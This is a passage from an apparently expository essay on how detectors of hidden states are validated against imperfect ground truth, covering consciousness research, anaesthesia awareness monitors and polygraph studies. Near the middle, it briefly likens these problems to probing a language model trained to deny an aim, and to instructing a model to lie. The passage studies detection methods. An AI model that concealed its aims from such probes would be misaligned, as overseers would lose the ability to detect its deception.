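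In the 2014 study, each image dominated for longer when people were only watching, according to the pupil measurements. Zaretskaya and Narinyan point out that images also dominate for longer when people pay less attention to them, and that activity fell in several areas outside the frontal lobe. Some of the drop in frontal activity may therefore be due to reduced attention rather than the lack of reporting.

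The calibration is only partly circular, because the reflexes could have failed to match the reports, and they do fail when the stripes are at right angles. The calibration can't reveal an error in the reports, or a match that stops holding when people stop reporting. The method still removes a confound. If frontal activity continues to follow perception when nobody has to report anything, preparing a report can't fully explain that activity.

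### People keep thinking when they stop reporting

Block's main objection is that subjects can still think about what they see when they don't have to report it. He calls this the "bored monkey" problem. In some no-report experiments, monkeys spend hours looking at stripes that seem to move up and then down. A monkey with nothing else to do might think about the upward motion while seeing it. Electrodes in its prefrontal cortex would then pick up a signal that matches its perception perfectly but comes from the thought.

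*The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings by Kapoor and colleagues in which the activity of prefrontal neurons in monkeys followed the perceived image without any report. Block notes that the monkeys in one earlier experiment had never learned to discriminate the images, which makes a hidden decision less likely but doesn't rule out idle thought.

To fix this, he proposes making the changes in experience impossible to notice, so that nobody thinks about them. His example is a 2015 experiment by Brascamp, Blake and Knapen. Each eye saw a different field of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction. When the two fields had different colours, people noticed each switch from one eye's image to the other's. When the colours were the same, the constant changes of direction hid the switches, and people could pick them out no better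 than chance. The fMRI scans showed a frontal response to the noticeable switches and no detectable response to the hidden ones.

The evidence that an unnoticed switch changes what a person experiences still comes from reports. In a separate test, Brascamp's team showed the two eyes different numbers of dots and asked people how dense the field looked. Their answers tended to match one eye's dots rather than a blend of the two, which suggests that they were seeing one image at a time.

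Duman and colleagues, drawing on a reply by Phillips and Morales, accept that the result may show that switches don't start in the frontal lobe, but deny that it rules out a role for the frontal lobe in awareness of those switches. People in this experiment consciously saw a change every 300 milliseconds. If the prefrontal cortex responds to every such change, a switch between the eyes produces no extra activity for the scanner to detect. Block concedes that the differences between two fields of dots may be too fine for fMRI, and that electrodes on the surface of the brain might detect them.

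Duman and colleagues also raise a problem that they think Block's repair doesn't solve. Without a task, people get bored and their minds wander, so the frontal activity may disappear because their attention is elsewhere. Block had set mind-wandering aside because, unlike thinking about the images, it isn't synchronised with them and so can't produce a signal that follows them. That is a good answer when researchers find a frontal signal, but it doesn't help when they find none, because inattention at random moments can still weaken the average response and hide activity related to perception.

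### Giving people something else to do

Giving people a different task is one way to prevent boredom. Duman and colleagues describe a three-phase experiment by Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, people worked on a distracting task while an unexpected shape appeared, and questions afterwards showed that at least half had not noticed it. In the second, they did the same task but saw the shape, because the questions had alerted them to it. In the third, their task was about the shape itself. The P3 is a brain wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds after an event, and supporters of global workspace theory had linked it to consciousness. It did not differ reliably between the first two phases, and appeared only in the third, when the shape became relevant to the task.

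Duman and colleagues object that the second and third phases differ in several ways besides reporting. This is true, but the comparison between the first two phases, where the task was the same and awareness differed, counts more against the P3. Its weakness is that the labels depend on what people remembered when questioned. *Is there a conscious perception finish line?* (2020) describes a later experiment on the same brain wave that also used a memory test to check that people had seen the images they didn't report. Such designs collect reports after the brain recording instead of during it.

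The largest experiment of this kind comes from the Cogitate collaboration, in which supporters of two rival theories agreed on predictions in advance and neutral teams tested them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people. Participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. In some blocks they looked for one face and one object, which made the letters and shapes irrelevant, and in others they looked for a letter and a shape instead. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people consciously saw the irrelevant images.

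The researchers then trained software to tell faces from objects using brain activity from blocks where both were irrelevant to the task, and tested it on blocks where they were relevant. With recordings from electrodes inside the skull, the software was right more than 95% of the time using activity from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using prefrontal activity, compared with 50% for guessing. The prefrontal cortex therefore carries some information about what people see even when they have no reason to report it. However, the electrodes and fMRI found no reliable prefrontal information about which way a face was turned, although people plainly saw this and activity at the back of the brain reflected it. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted second burst of activity when an image disappeared.

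These failures are evidence against the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of. They are hard to explain by weak images or the task, but they could reflect the limits of the recordings, which didn't include single neurons. In February 2026 Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published a protocol for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice, in which single neurons are easier to record.

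The positive result is harder to interpret. The experiment had no unseen images for comparison, and the prefrontal information about faces might come from processing that doesn't require consciousness, or from a passing thought about the face. Ferrante and colleagues defend leaving out unseen images by saying that they wanted to test the theories' predictions, not to discover the neural basis of consciousness. A theory that says every conscious experience requires a certain brain activity can fail such a test even if every image is visible. But an experiment without unseen images cannot validate a detector of consciousness, because it can't measure how often the detector gives false alarms.

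### Signal strength

Adding unseen images brings in another confound. People usually process the images they see better than the images they miss, so a difference in brain activity or behaviour between the two may reflect better processing rather than consciousness.

Researchers measure how well a person can tell a signal from background noise with a quantity called d′. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average sensory activity with the signal present and the average with noise alone. They calculate it from the person's hit rate and false-alarm rate:

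d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. So does a more cautious person with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. They are equally sensitive, but the first says "yes" to far more of the signals, so an experiment that sorts trials by report would divide their trials into "seen" and "unseen" differently. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort and colleagues found in simulations that such caution inflates the measured brain effects. They also found in two EEG experiments that people's thresholds for saying "seen" affect the results.

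Michel's objection goes further. *Consciousness doesn't do that* (Michel 2026, summarised in Grilo 2026) argues that nearly every technique for making an image unconscious works by reducing signal strength, meaning how well a person can discriminate the image. If people then fail to learn from the image, the cause may be the weak signal. For example, one group found that people couldn't learn which action earned a reward when such techniques hid the cues, and concluded that this learning requires consciousness. But monkeys with blindsight managed a similar task. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex removes the experience of seeing in part of the visual field but leaves some ability to respond to what is there.

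Hakwan Lau has long made a similar case. In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (2026), which Neuroscience News summarises, Lau and colleagues argue that the popular methods often change the brain's general capacity to process information as well as the experience itself. They count binocular rivalry among these methods, so replacing reports with eye movements would not remove the problem.

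One proposed remedy is performance matching, in which researchers adjust the images until people discriminate them equally well in the conscious and unconscious conditions, then look for differences that remain. Persaud and colleagues did this with a blindsight patient known as GY, matching his accuracy in the sighted and blind parts of his visual field. He was still worse at betting on whether his answers were right when the images fell in the blind part. Signal strength can't easily explain that difference, so knowledge of one's own accuracy is a better candidate than most for a sign of consciousness.

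### Confound or component

Matching on signal strength makes sense only if signal strength is separate from consciousness. Comparing only basketball players with equally long bones wouldn't show whether height helps, because long bones are most of what makes people tall. Michel and Lau reply that signal strength and consciousness dissociate, as in blindsight, so they can't be the same thing.

Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks this reply is too quick in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*. Height can also change while bone length stays the same, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, but bone length is still a component of height. If global workspace theory is right, and discrimination is one of the tasks that the central broadcast makes possible, then matching discrimination removes part of what researchers are trying to study. They can therefore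 trust matching only if they already reject this version of the theory, so using matched experiments as evidence against it would be circular.

In the discussion below the post, Michel answers that the gaps in blindsight are far larger than a centimetre of height. He also asks for a principled way to tell when signal strength is a confound, since everyone agrees that it sometimes is. For example, if researchers made people "unconscious" of an image with glasses that blurred it beyond use, they would find that every visual ability requires consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers notes that a strong signal might also produce consciousness, which in turn produces the ability. He thinks the dissociations don't exclude such models, but that defenders of such models still have to establish them.

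Schwitzgebel largely accepts Michel's weaker demand that an unconscious condition contain usable unconscious vision, and his objection doesn't undermine it. Many experiments don't meet even this demand. In a 2021 study of people and monkeys, a cue shown for 250 milliseconds sped up eye movements to a target, and a cue shown for 33 milliseconds slowed them down. The researchers took this as evidence that monkeys are conscious, but the short cue may just have been too weak for the animals to learn the rule.

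Exact matching is a stronger demand, and whether it is fair depends on the theory in question. Michel also recommends a design that avoids this difficulty by varying signal strength instead of holding it constant. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where an image had not appeared. He did worse than chance in his blind field, and strengthening the signal by raising the image's contrast made him do even worse, so a lack of signal can't explain the failure. The result still depends on GY's own statements that he saw nothing, and the philosopher Ian Phillips disputes that blindsight is perception without consciousness.

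## Checking anaesthesia monitors against responses and later memories

The hidden property here is whether a surgical patient under general anaesthesia is aware of the operation. Unlike people with blindsight, these patients usually can't answer questions, partly because of the anaesthetic and often because they have also been given a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the body so that doctors can insert a breathing tube and position the patient. Anaesthetists have three imperfect reference standards: whether patients move or answer, what they remember afterwards, and whether they squeeze with a hand that the muscle relaxant has not reached. These standards fail in different cases, so researchers can use one to find cases that another misses.

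### States that look alike from outside

Calling a patient "unresponsive" means only that they don't do what someone asks. They may be unconscious, with no experience at all. They may be disconnected, which Martial and Gosseries define in *Unresponsive but Not Necessarily Unconscious* as having experiences without being aware of the surroundings. Dreaming is the usual example. Or they may be connected, hearing voices or feeling the surgery but unable to show it. Amnesia is a separate matter, because a patient who heard everything may remember nothing an hour later.

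| Actual state of a paralysed patient | Can answer a voice | Can squeeze with an unparalysed hand | Can describe it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, forms a memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connected, forms no memory | No | Yes | No |
| Disconnected | No | No | Sometimes |
| Unconscious | No | No | No |

### Movement, response to voice and the bispectral index

The simplest check is whether the patient moves when the surgeon cuts, but movement is weak evidence about consciousness. *What does the bispectral EEG index monitor?* (Chan and Gin, 2000) cites experiments in which rats without a working forebrain needed the same dose of anaesthetic as intact rats to stop reacting to a painful stimulus. A response to a spoken command is better evidence, since the patient has to understand the words. Neither check works once a muscle relaxant takes effect, and anaesthetists use a relaxant in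 62% of general anaesthetics, according to *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026).

The bispectral index (BIS), which the company Aspect Medical Systems introduced in 1992, gives anaesthetists a number to watch instead. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* sets out most of the procedure:

1. Electrodes on the forehead record the EEG, and software removes interference from the heartbeat, blinking and mains electricity.
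2. The software calculates several sub-measures. One is the share of the last minute in which the EEG was almost flat, which rises in deep anaesthesia. Another compares the power of fast waves (30 to 47 cycles per second) with that of slower ones (11 to 20). A third measures how closely waves of different frequencies keep in step.
3. A formula combines the sub-measures, with different weights at different depths of anaesthesia, into a number from 0 (a flat EEG) to 100 (fully awake).

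During surgery, anaesthetists usually aim for a value between 40 and 60.

The manufacturer keeps the exact BIS formula secret. *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed it from the recordings of 5,427 patients, with a typical error of about four points. In the deepest range, the reconstructed formula is roughly 42.1 − 0.42 × the percentage of time the EEG was flat, so a patient whose EEG was flat for 80% of the last minute gets a BIS of about 8.5. At lighter levels, the reconstruction also depends on electrical activity from the muscles. Strong muscle activity was enough to put a reading above 61, regardless of the slower brain waves.

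The company's scientists derived the weights from data on about 5,000 people under various anaesthetics. The first version predicted whether patients would move at the first cut. Chan and Gin report that the company dropped this target in 1993 and tuned later versions to the degree of sedation that four common drugs produce. A standard way to measure sedation is to check whether people respond to a voice. Half of people stop responding to a spoken command at a BIS between 67 and 79, depending on the study.

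Later studies may find that BIS falls as the dose rises and patients stop answering. This largely repeats, on new patients, the comparison used to set the index's weights, so the result is partly due to how the index was made. Such a study still tests whether the formula generalises, for instance to an unfamiliar drug. But it can't separate consciousness from sedation or responsiveness, because in the people on whom the company tuned the index, consciousness and responsiveness usually faded together as sedation deepened.

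Clinical practice can hide informative disagreements between the monitor and the drug dose. Chan and Gin advise anaesthetists who see a high BIS in a patient on a very large dose to look for an artefact. That is sensible in an operating theatre, since the patient is probably unconscious. But using the same rule to validate the monitor would be circular, because the dose would determine which readings count as errors.

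### What patients remember

Patients' later memories provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on movement during the operation. After surgery, staff ask patients whether they remember anything between falling asleep and waking up, often using a short standard interview called the Brice questionnaire. In a large American study, about 0.13% of patients, or roughly one in 770, remembered being aware during surgery, according to *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"*.

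*Awareness During Anaesthesia* describes the B-Aware trial, which tested BIS by recall in 2,500 patients at high risk of awareness. Of those with a BIS monitor, 0.17% remembered part of the operation, compared with 0.91% of those without one. If the groups were about equal in size, these rates correspond to 2 patients and 11. Preventing such memories matters a great deal in itself, because some of these patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder. But the result doesn't show how BIS prevented them. Doctors using the monitor may have kept more patients unconscious, or they may only have given enough drug to stop memories from forming, which takes less than unconsciousness does.

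Small trials that measure remembered awareness show almost nothing about awareness. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (Kumar, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) found no remembered awareness among 200 patients, with or without BIS. At the usual rate of 0.13%, any group of 200 patients has a 77% chance of including no cases. The BIS group also received nearly a quarter less anaesthetic, and interviews days later are badly suited to detecting whether this left more of them briefly conscious of their surroundings during surgery.

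### A hand that the drug does not reach

The isolated forearm technique looks for connected consciousness while it is happening:

1. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to a pressure that stops the blood flow.
2. The relaxant paralyses the rest of the body, but no blood carries it into the forearm and hand.
3. Someone asks the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze twice if they are in pain.
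4. The anaesthetist releases the cuff after about 20 minutes, because an arm without blood stops working too.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested whether 260 adults under anaesthesia would respond to requests, in ordinary surgical practice at six sites. Shortly after doctors inserted the breathing tube, 12 patients (4.6%) squeezed a hand when asked, and 5 of the 12 signalled pain. None of the 253 patients interviewed after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

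A second study, led by Richard Lennertz with Sanders as senior author, tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. Thirty-seven (11%) responded, and about half of these signalled pain. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly remembered the surgery. Responses were less common when doctors gave anaesthetic continuously before inserting the tube than when they relied on a single starting dose.

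That makes 37 responders for every patient who remembered the operation. Comparing the 4.6% in the first study with the usual recall rate of 0.13% gives a similar ratio, about 35 to 1. The second comparison is rough, since the squeeze test covered only a few minutes and the recall rate covers whole operations in other hospitals. But the ratio is large enough to matter greatly when someone validates a monitor on recall alone.

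Suppose that 460 of 10,000 patients are connected at some point, and that 13 of these later remember it. One monitor gives an alarm for exactly the 460 who were connected, while another gives an alarm only for the 13 who remember.

| Monitor | Sensitivity scored on recall | Specificity scored on recall | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms for every connected patient | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
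| Alarms only for patients who will remember | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |

If monitors are scored against later recall, a perfect monitor that detects all 460 cases of awareness appears to be right only 13 times. A monitor that detects only the 13 remembered cases and misses the other 447 would score better. An engineer who tried to remove the 447 apparent false alarms would be making the monitor detect memory formation instead of awareness.

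Existing monitors also perform worse when judged by the squeeze test than by their agreement with sedation. In the 2017 study, depth-of-anaesthesia readings after intubation averaged 52 in patients who squeezed and 43 in those who did not, with a standard deviation of 16 in each group. If the readings follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.65, and an alarm set to sound above 60 would detect about 31% of the responders and give a false alarm for 14% of the others. These figures are imprecise because there were only 12 responders, but the responders' average reading was well inside the range that anaesthetists aim for.

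### Awake volunteers who cannot move

A more direct test is to paralyse people who are fully awake. In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues gave ten volunteers muscle relaxants but no anaesthetic. The volunteers communicated through an isolated forearm, which showed that they were awake. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the median BIS fell to 66 with one relaxant and 73 with the other, while the raw EEG stayed the same except for the loss of muscle and eye-movement signals. In some volunteers BIS dropped below 60 for several minutes, and the lowest readings were in the mid-40s, which an anaesthetist would read as adequate surgical anaesthesia.

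The company's data could not easily have revealed this fault. Awake people have active forehead muscles and deeply anaesthetised people mostly don't, so any index that uses muscle activity gets better at telling them apart. This confound stops helping when a muscle relaxant removes the activity, which is when anaesthetists most need the monitor. BIS is not the only monitor with this fault. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, played the same EEG recordings into a competing monitor, and its readings fell in much the same way.

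Halder and colleagues extended the test to measures from consciousness research. They reanalysed recordings that Australian researchers made between 2006 and 2008 of six volunteers in three conditions: awake and able to move, awake and paralysed, and paralysed under deep sedation with the anaesthetic propofol. A measure of awareness should stay the same between the first two conditions, because paralysis changes muscle activity but not awareness. It should change between the last two, because the volunteers were paralysed in both but, as far as anyone can tell, less aware under sedation.

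The researchers trained software on only the first and last conditions, which is how people usually develop such measures, then tested it on five-second stretches of EEG from the awake, paralysed volunteers. Lempel-Ziv complexity had separated the training conditions almost perfectly, but it classified none of the awake, paralysed stretches as aware. On average, complexity fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when the volunteers were paralysed and to 0.55 when they were also sedated, so about three quarters of the total drop was not due to sedation. Halder and colleagues think muscle activity probably affects PCI less, because PCI measures the response to a pulse.

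Alpha-wave power (8 to 13 cycles per second) was the best of the main measures, correctly identifying 93% of the periods when volunteers were awake but paralysed. Because there were only six volunteers, the confidence interval is wide, from 44% to 97%. Different anaesthetics also change alpha waves in different ways, so Halder and colleagues do not generalise beyond propofol. Overall power between 1 and 20 cycles per second did slightly better, but it was the best of 55 candidates in an exploratory search, so some of its lead may be due to chance.

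Their "unaware" label also has a weakness. The researchers had to release the cuff before the sedation began, so the volunteers could not signal while sedated. All six later said they remembered nothing from that period, but propofol impairs memory, so they may have been aware and forgotten it. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about false "unaware" verdicts, because the volunteers could answer while awake, but weaker evidence about false "aware" ones.

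### Ketamine and dreams

Ketamine separates responsiveness from consciousness in another way. People who stop responding on it often describe vivid experiences afterwards, like the ketamine dreamers with high PCI scores. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* warns that lying still is an especially poor sign of unconsciousness with this drug. Chan and Gin name ketamine and nitrous oxide as exceptions to the general agreement between BIS and sedation. A study that treats sedation as the ground truth must count a high BIS in an unresponsive patient on ketamine as an error. If the patient later describes a dream, the reading may have been correct, though the index may also have been high for an unrelated reason.

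Dreams also occur with drugs that BIS is supposed to work with. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men propofol or dexmedetomidine, another sedative, until they stopped responding, then woke them and immediately interviewed them. Most reported experiences from the time they were unresponsive.

Figures like these depend on who can be interviewed. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports another experiment, in which 65 people became unresponsive on propofol, dexmedetomidine or the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane. The researchers managed to interview 40 of them, and 24 described dream-like experiences. The true share for all 65 could be from 37%, if none of the other 25 had any experience, to 75%, if they all did. It could be higher still if some of those interviewed had forgotten theirs. The team could not interview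 any of the unresponsive people on S-ketamine, a form of ketamine, because the drug was still affecting them.

*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. Large clinical trials typically found that 3% to 8% of patients remembered a dream, while laboratory experiments often found 40% to 80%. Much of the difference probably arises because people remember more when someone asks them immediately. Seven clinical studies in adults found no relation between dreaming and BIS during surgery, and four found more dreaming at lower values, the opposite of what a detector of experience should show. However, patients can't reliably say when a dream occurred. Two studies linked dreaming to a higher BIS on awakening, so some of the dreams may have occurred in the last minutes before the patient woke.

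This means that a low BIS can't support the claim that someone had no experience at all. BIS can still be useful to an anaesthetist, whose main concern is that the patient should not experience the operation. Dreams are mostly pleasant, and the review found that patients who reported them were generally no more likely to have been aware of the surgery.

### What a squeeze shows

A patient who doesn't squeeze may be unconscious or dreaming, or, as in other command-following tests, may not have heard or understood the request. After 20 minutes, the hand may no longer be able to squeeze. Sanders and colleagues call their 4.6% a conservative estimate, and earlier studies had suggested rates of up to 37% after a painful stimulus. The absence of a squeeze therefore makes connected consciousness less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it gives almost no evidence about whether the patient was dreaming.

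This affects detectors that use the squeeze as a label. *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* classified 40 patients as conscious or unconscious by whether they squeezed a hand on request, including with an isolated arm. This put anyone who was dreaming in the unconscious group. An index trained on these labels might detect connection well, but it would learn to classify dreaming patients as unconscious.

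It is harder to tell whether a patient could squeeze without being conscious. Command following during absence seizures raises this possibility, and a hand may also close simply because someone is holding it. Lennertz's team checked for this by also speaking a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. This suggests that the meaning of the words mattered, though the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049). For most of the 37 responders, the comparison doesn't distinguish an answer from a movement triggered by a voice. A connected patient might also squeeze after nonsense to be noticed.

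Squeezing twice to report pain is better evidence, because the patient has to understand a condition and choose between responses. Answers to questions with known answers would be better still. If a patient squeezed twice for their own name and once for a stranger's, several times in a row, the responses would be hard to explain as a reflex.

### Separating connection from consciousness in the EEG

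Recent work looks for EEG markers that distinguish different states of consciousness and connection. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* describes an evaluation by Casey and colleagues of ten published markers. They repeatedly woke people from sedation or sleep, asked what they had just experienced, and used the answers to label the 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening as connected, disconnected or unconscious. A drop in the influence of frontal activity on activity further back was most consistently associated with losing connection to the surroundings. Two other markers, the irregularity of the signal and how steeply its power falls at higher frequencies, differed most consistently between dreaming and unconsciousness. Most markers that varied with consciousness also varied with connection.

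These labels are better than "responsive" and "unresponsive", but, like the labels in the PCI benchmark, they depend on memory. The cohorts were also small, and according to the ketamine review, none of these measures is a validated bedside test.

Muscle activity remains a problem for comparisons of this kind. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, from December 2025, compared EEG markers across four datasets and found that spectral power and peak frequency tracked the loss of consciousness under propofol and in sleep. In Halder's volunteers, the peak frequency of alpha waves barely separated ordinary waking from sedation, and several markers that did separate them failed once the awake volunteers were paralysed. Adding datasets in which awake people can move and unconscious people lie still won't expose that failure. *Correlates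 of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, from 2024, took a more promising approach, using the technique to look for signs of connection in 25 anaesthetised volunteers. All had received a muscle relaxant, so differences in general muscle tone are less likely to explain what separates those who squeeze from those who don't.

### A second channel with a known reason to work

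The forearm technique lets an otherwise paralysed patient respond with one hand. Anaesthetists know why paralysis prevents other responses but not this one, so for this one cause of error they don't have to assume that the two checks fail independently. A second EEG index would not have helped, because the same muscle signals affected both commercial monitors.

Other fields can copy this method if they know what blocks the first response and can find a second response that isn't blocked. Paralysed patients, for example, can respond by imagining tennis during a brain scan. When a language model has learned to deny an aim, the obstacle is its training, which may have changed any part of the network. A probe can read the model's activations instead of relying on what the model says, but nothing like the cuff guarantees that training left that signal unchanged.

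## Checking polygraphs against mock crimes and confessions

Investigators can't simply trust a suspect's answers, so American examiners have used the polygraph since the early twentieth century to look for signs of lying in bodily reactions. It is the longest-studied lie detector, and researchers have checked it in two ways. Some ask volunteers to commit a pretend crime and deny it. Others collect polygraph records from real suspects and use later confessions to establish who was lying.

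### How the test works

A polygraph records sweating (from the electrical properties of the skin), breathing and blood pressure. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so a strong response to "Did you stab John?" could come from guilt or from fear of a false accusation. Examiners therefore usually rely on the comparison-question test, which *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) describes and criticises. The test mixes relevant questions about the crime with comparison questions such as "Have you ever lied to a person in a position of authority?" Almost everyone has, but would rather deny it. The theory is that innocent people worry more about the comparison questions and guilty people about the relevant ones.

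For each pair of questions, the examiner gives each bodily measure a score from −3 (a much stronger reaction to the relevant question) to +3 (a much stronger reaction to the comparison question). Under a common rule, a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive. Three measures, three pairs of questions and three repetitions give 27 scores, so an average of about −0.22 is enough to fail.

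Iacono doubts the theory that innocent suspects react more strongly to the comparison questions and guilty suspects to the relevant ones. He argues that most innocent suspects realise their fate depends on the relevant questions, and may react more strongly to those. Guilty suspects can pass by boosting their reactions to the comparison questions, for example by biting their tongues or doing mental arithmetic. He cites work in which at least half of the guilty participants beat the test after less than 30 minutes of instruction.

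### Mock crimes

In a typical laboratory study, researchers assign volunteers at random to commit a mock theft or not, tell everyone to deny it, and have someone who doesn't know the assignments score the charts. In *The comparison question polygraph test*, Honts and Reavy ran a mock-crime experiment of this kind with 250 paid participants. The labels are certain, as they are when researchers instruct a language model to lie. Random assignment also makes the guilty group unlikely to be more anxious to begin with.

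The most thorough review of this work is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote for the US government. In 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 tests, the median AUROC was 0.86. But among studies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%.

The main doubt about these studies is whether volunteers care enough about passing the test. David Raskin and Robert Hare tried to raise the stakes by running a mock theft in a Canadian prison, where anyone who passed got $20, almost a month's wages for a prison job. That was still far less than a suspect stands to lose. Higher stakes could change accuracy in either direction, because they would make guilty people more afraid of detection and innocent people more afraid of a false accusation. The National Research Council found only one laboratory study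 with stakes that mattered outside the test room, and it was too small to be useful.

Volunteers usually take the test right after the mock crime. Iacono points out that real suspects have often denied the accusation many times before they take the test, and may have stopped reacting to it.

### How confessions hide the errors

Real cases have real stakes, but nobody assigned the guilt. Researchers usually treat a suspect's confession as proof of guilt, and a confession by someone else as proof that the suspect is innocent. An examiner who knows nothing about the case then rescores the charts. Iacono's objection is that the polygraph result helps to determine which cases get a label:

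1. Police mostly turn to the polygraph when other evidence is too weak to solve a case.
2. They interrogate suspects who fail, and usually not those who pass.
3. Some guilty suspects who fail confess. Guilty suspects who pass rarely do, and neither do most innocent suspects who fail.
4. Researchers can use only cases with a confession, so both kinds of error drop out of the study.

Suppose the test is no better than chance and fails 50 of 100 guilty suspects. Police interrogate only those 50, and 20 confess. The study leaves out the 50 guilty suspects who passed, so it contains 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, and reports a sensitivity of 100%. Rescoring the charts doesn't help, because examiners agree closely on how to score a chart even if the scores are unrelated to guilt. The correlation between the original and blind scores was 0.93 in a set of 267 charts that Iacono cites.

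The same thing happens with innocent suspects. In a 1991 thought experiment, Iacono imagined 800 crimes with two suspects each, one of them guilty. Police test the suspects in random order, stop when one fails, and get a confession from 20% of the guilty people who fail. If the test is no better than chance, 60 guilty suspects confess. In 20 of those cases, the innocent suspect was tested first and must have passed, or police would have stopped there. A study of these 60 guilty and 20 innocent suspects would find no errors.

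The National Research Council worked through a milder case, in which some guilty suspects who pass also confess. If *s* is the true sensitivity and guilty suspects who fail are *r* times as likely to confess as those who pass, then

apparent sensitivity = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

| True sensitivity | Confession equally likely either way | Three times as likely after failing | Only after failing |
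|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 67% | 67% | 86% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 100% |

The validation in the last column is fully circular, because any test that catches anyone would do at least as well. The validation in the middle column is only partly circular, because a better test still scores higher, although every test looks better than it is.

Some published figures are even less reliable. Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, describes a 1989 study by Murray of 552 criminal suspects. The polygraph indicated deception in 239, and examiners pressed them to confess. Of these, 104 did. Other people's confessions cleared 3 others who had failed and 18 of the 313 who had passed. Murray reported an accuracy of 99.4%, which assumes the polygraph was wrong only about the 3 who failed and were later cleared. No confession showed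 whether it was right about the remaining 427 suspects, and Ruscio argues that a coin toss might have done as well.

False confessions add to the problem, because an innocent person who fails the test and then confesses is counted as a correct result. Honts, Forrest and Stepanescu (2019) warn in *Polygraph Examiners Unable To Discriminate* that even professionals are unlikely to recognise a false confession, so examiners cannot be relied on to exclude these cases.

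### What defenders of the polygraph reply

In the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reject the thought experiment. They say that police commonly test every suspect, that guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, and that physical evidence or witnesses can settle a case. These are fair points against the extreme version, in which *r* is infinite, but *r* has to be close to 1 for the bias to disappear. They also call the 20% confession rate arbitrary, and cite a military programme in which over 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions. But if only people who fail confess, the apparent sensitivity is 100% whether a fifth of them confess or nearly all.

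Their better argument is that the bias should show up in the data, and they find no sign of it. They cite a 1996 study in which Honts rated how strongly the evidence in Canadian police files confirmed each suspect's guilt or innocence. Accuracy didn't depend significantly on the strength of the confirmation. But the study had only 21 guilty suspects. The original examiners' average score was −13.3 for the seven with the strongest confirmation, which required a confession, and −6.6 and −5.0 for the two groups with weaker confirmation. Iacono would predict this pattern, but in groups this small it could easily be chance. A blind scorer found a smaller difference in the same direction.

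Honts and Thurber also argue that if confessions inflated the field results, those results would be much better than the laboratory ones, and they cite their own meta-analysis as finding no such difference. But the published version, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), did find one. It combined 138 datasets and measured accuracy as a correlation between verdict and truth, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.77 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments.

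They attribute much of this to motivation, since accuracy was higher in studies with a reward than in those with no incentive, and highest in real cases. But the real cases were the field studies, so the analysis can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of confession labels. Among the experiments, where the labels are certain, offering a reward made no significant difference.

Wrongful convictions provide labels that don't come from interrogating people who failed a polygraph. Honts and Thurber cite a review of 215 exonerations in cases involving polygraphs. Before trial, 44 of the innocent defendants had passed and 23 had failed. A test at chance would be unlikely to produce a split this uneven, but the split implies a specificity of only about 66%. The sample is also biased. An innocent person who fails may be more likely to be convicted, which would make the test look less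 accurate than it is. Defence lawyers can arrange private tests and reveal only the favourable results, which makes it look more accurate.

### Field studies designed to avoid the bias

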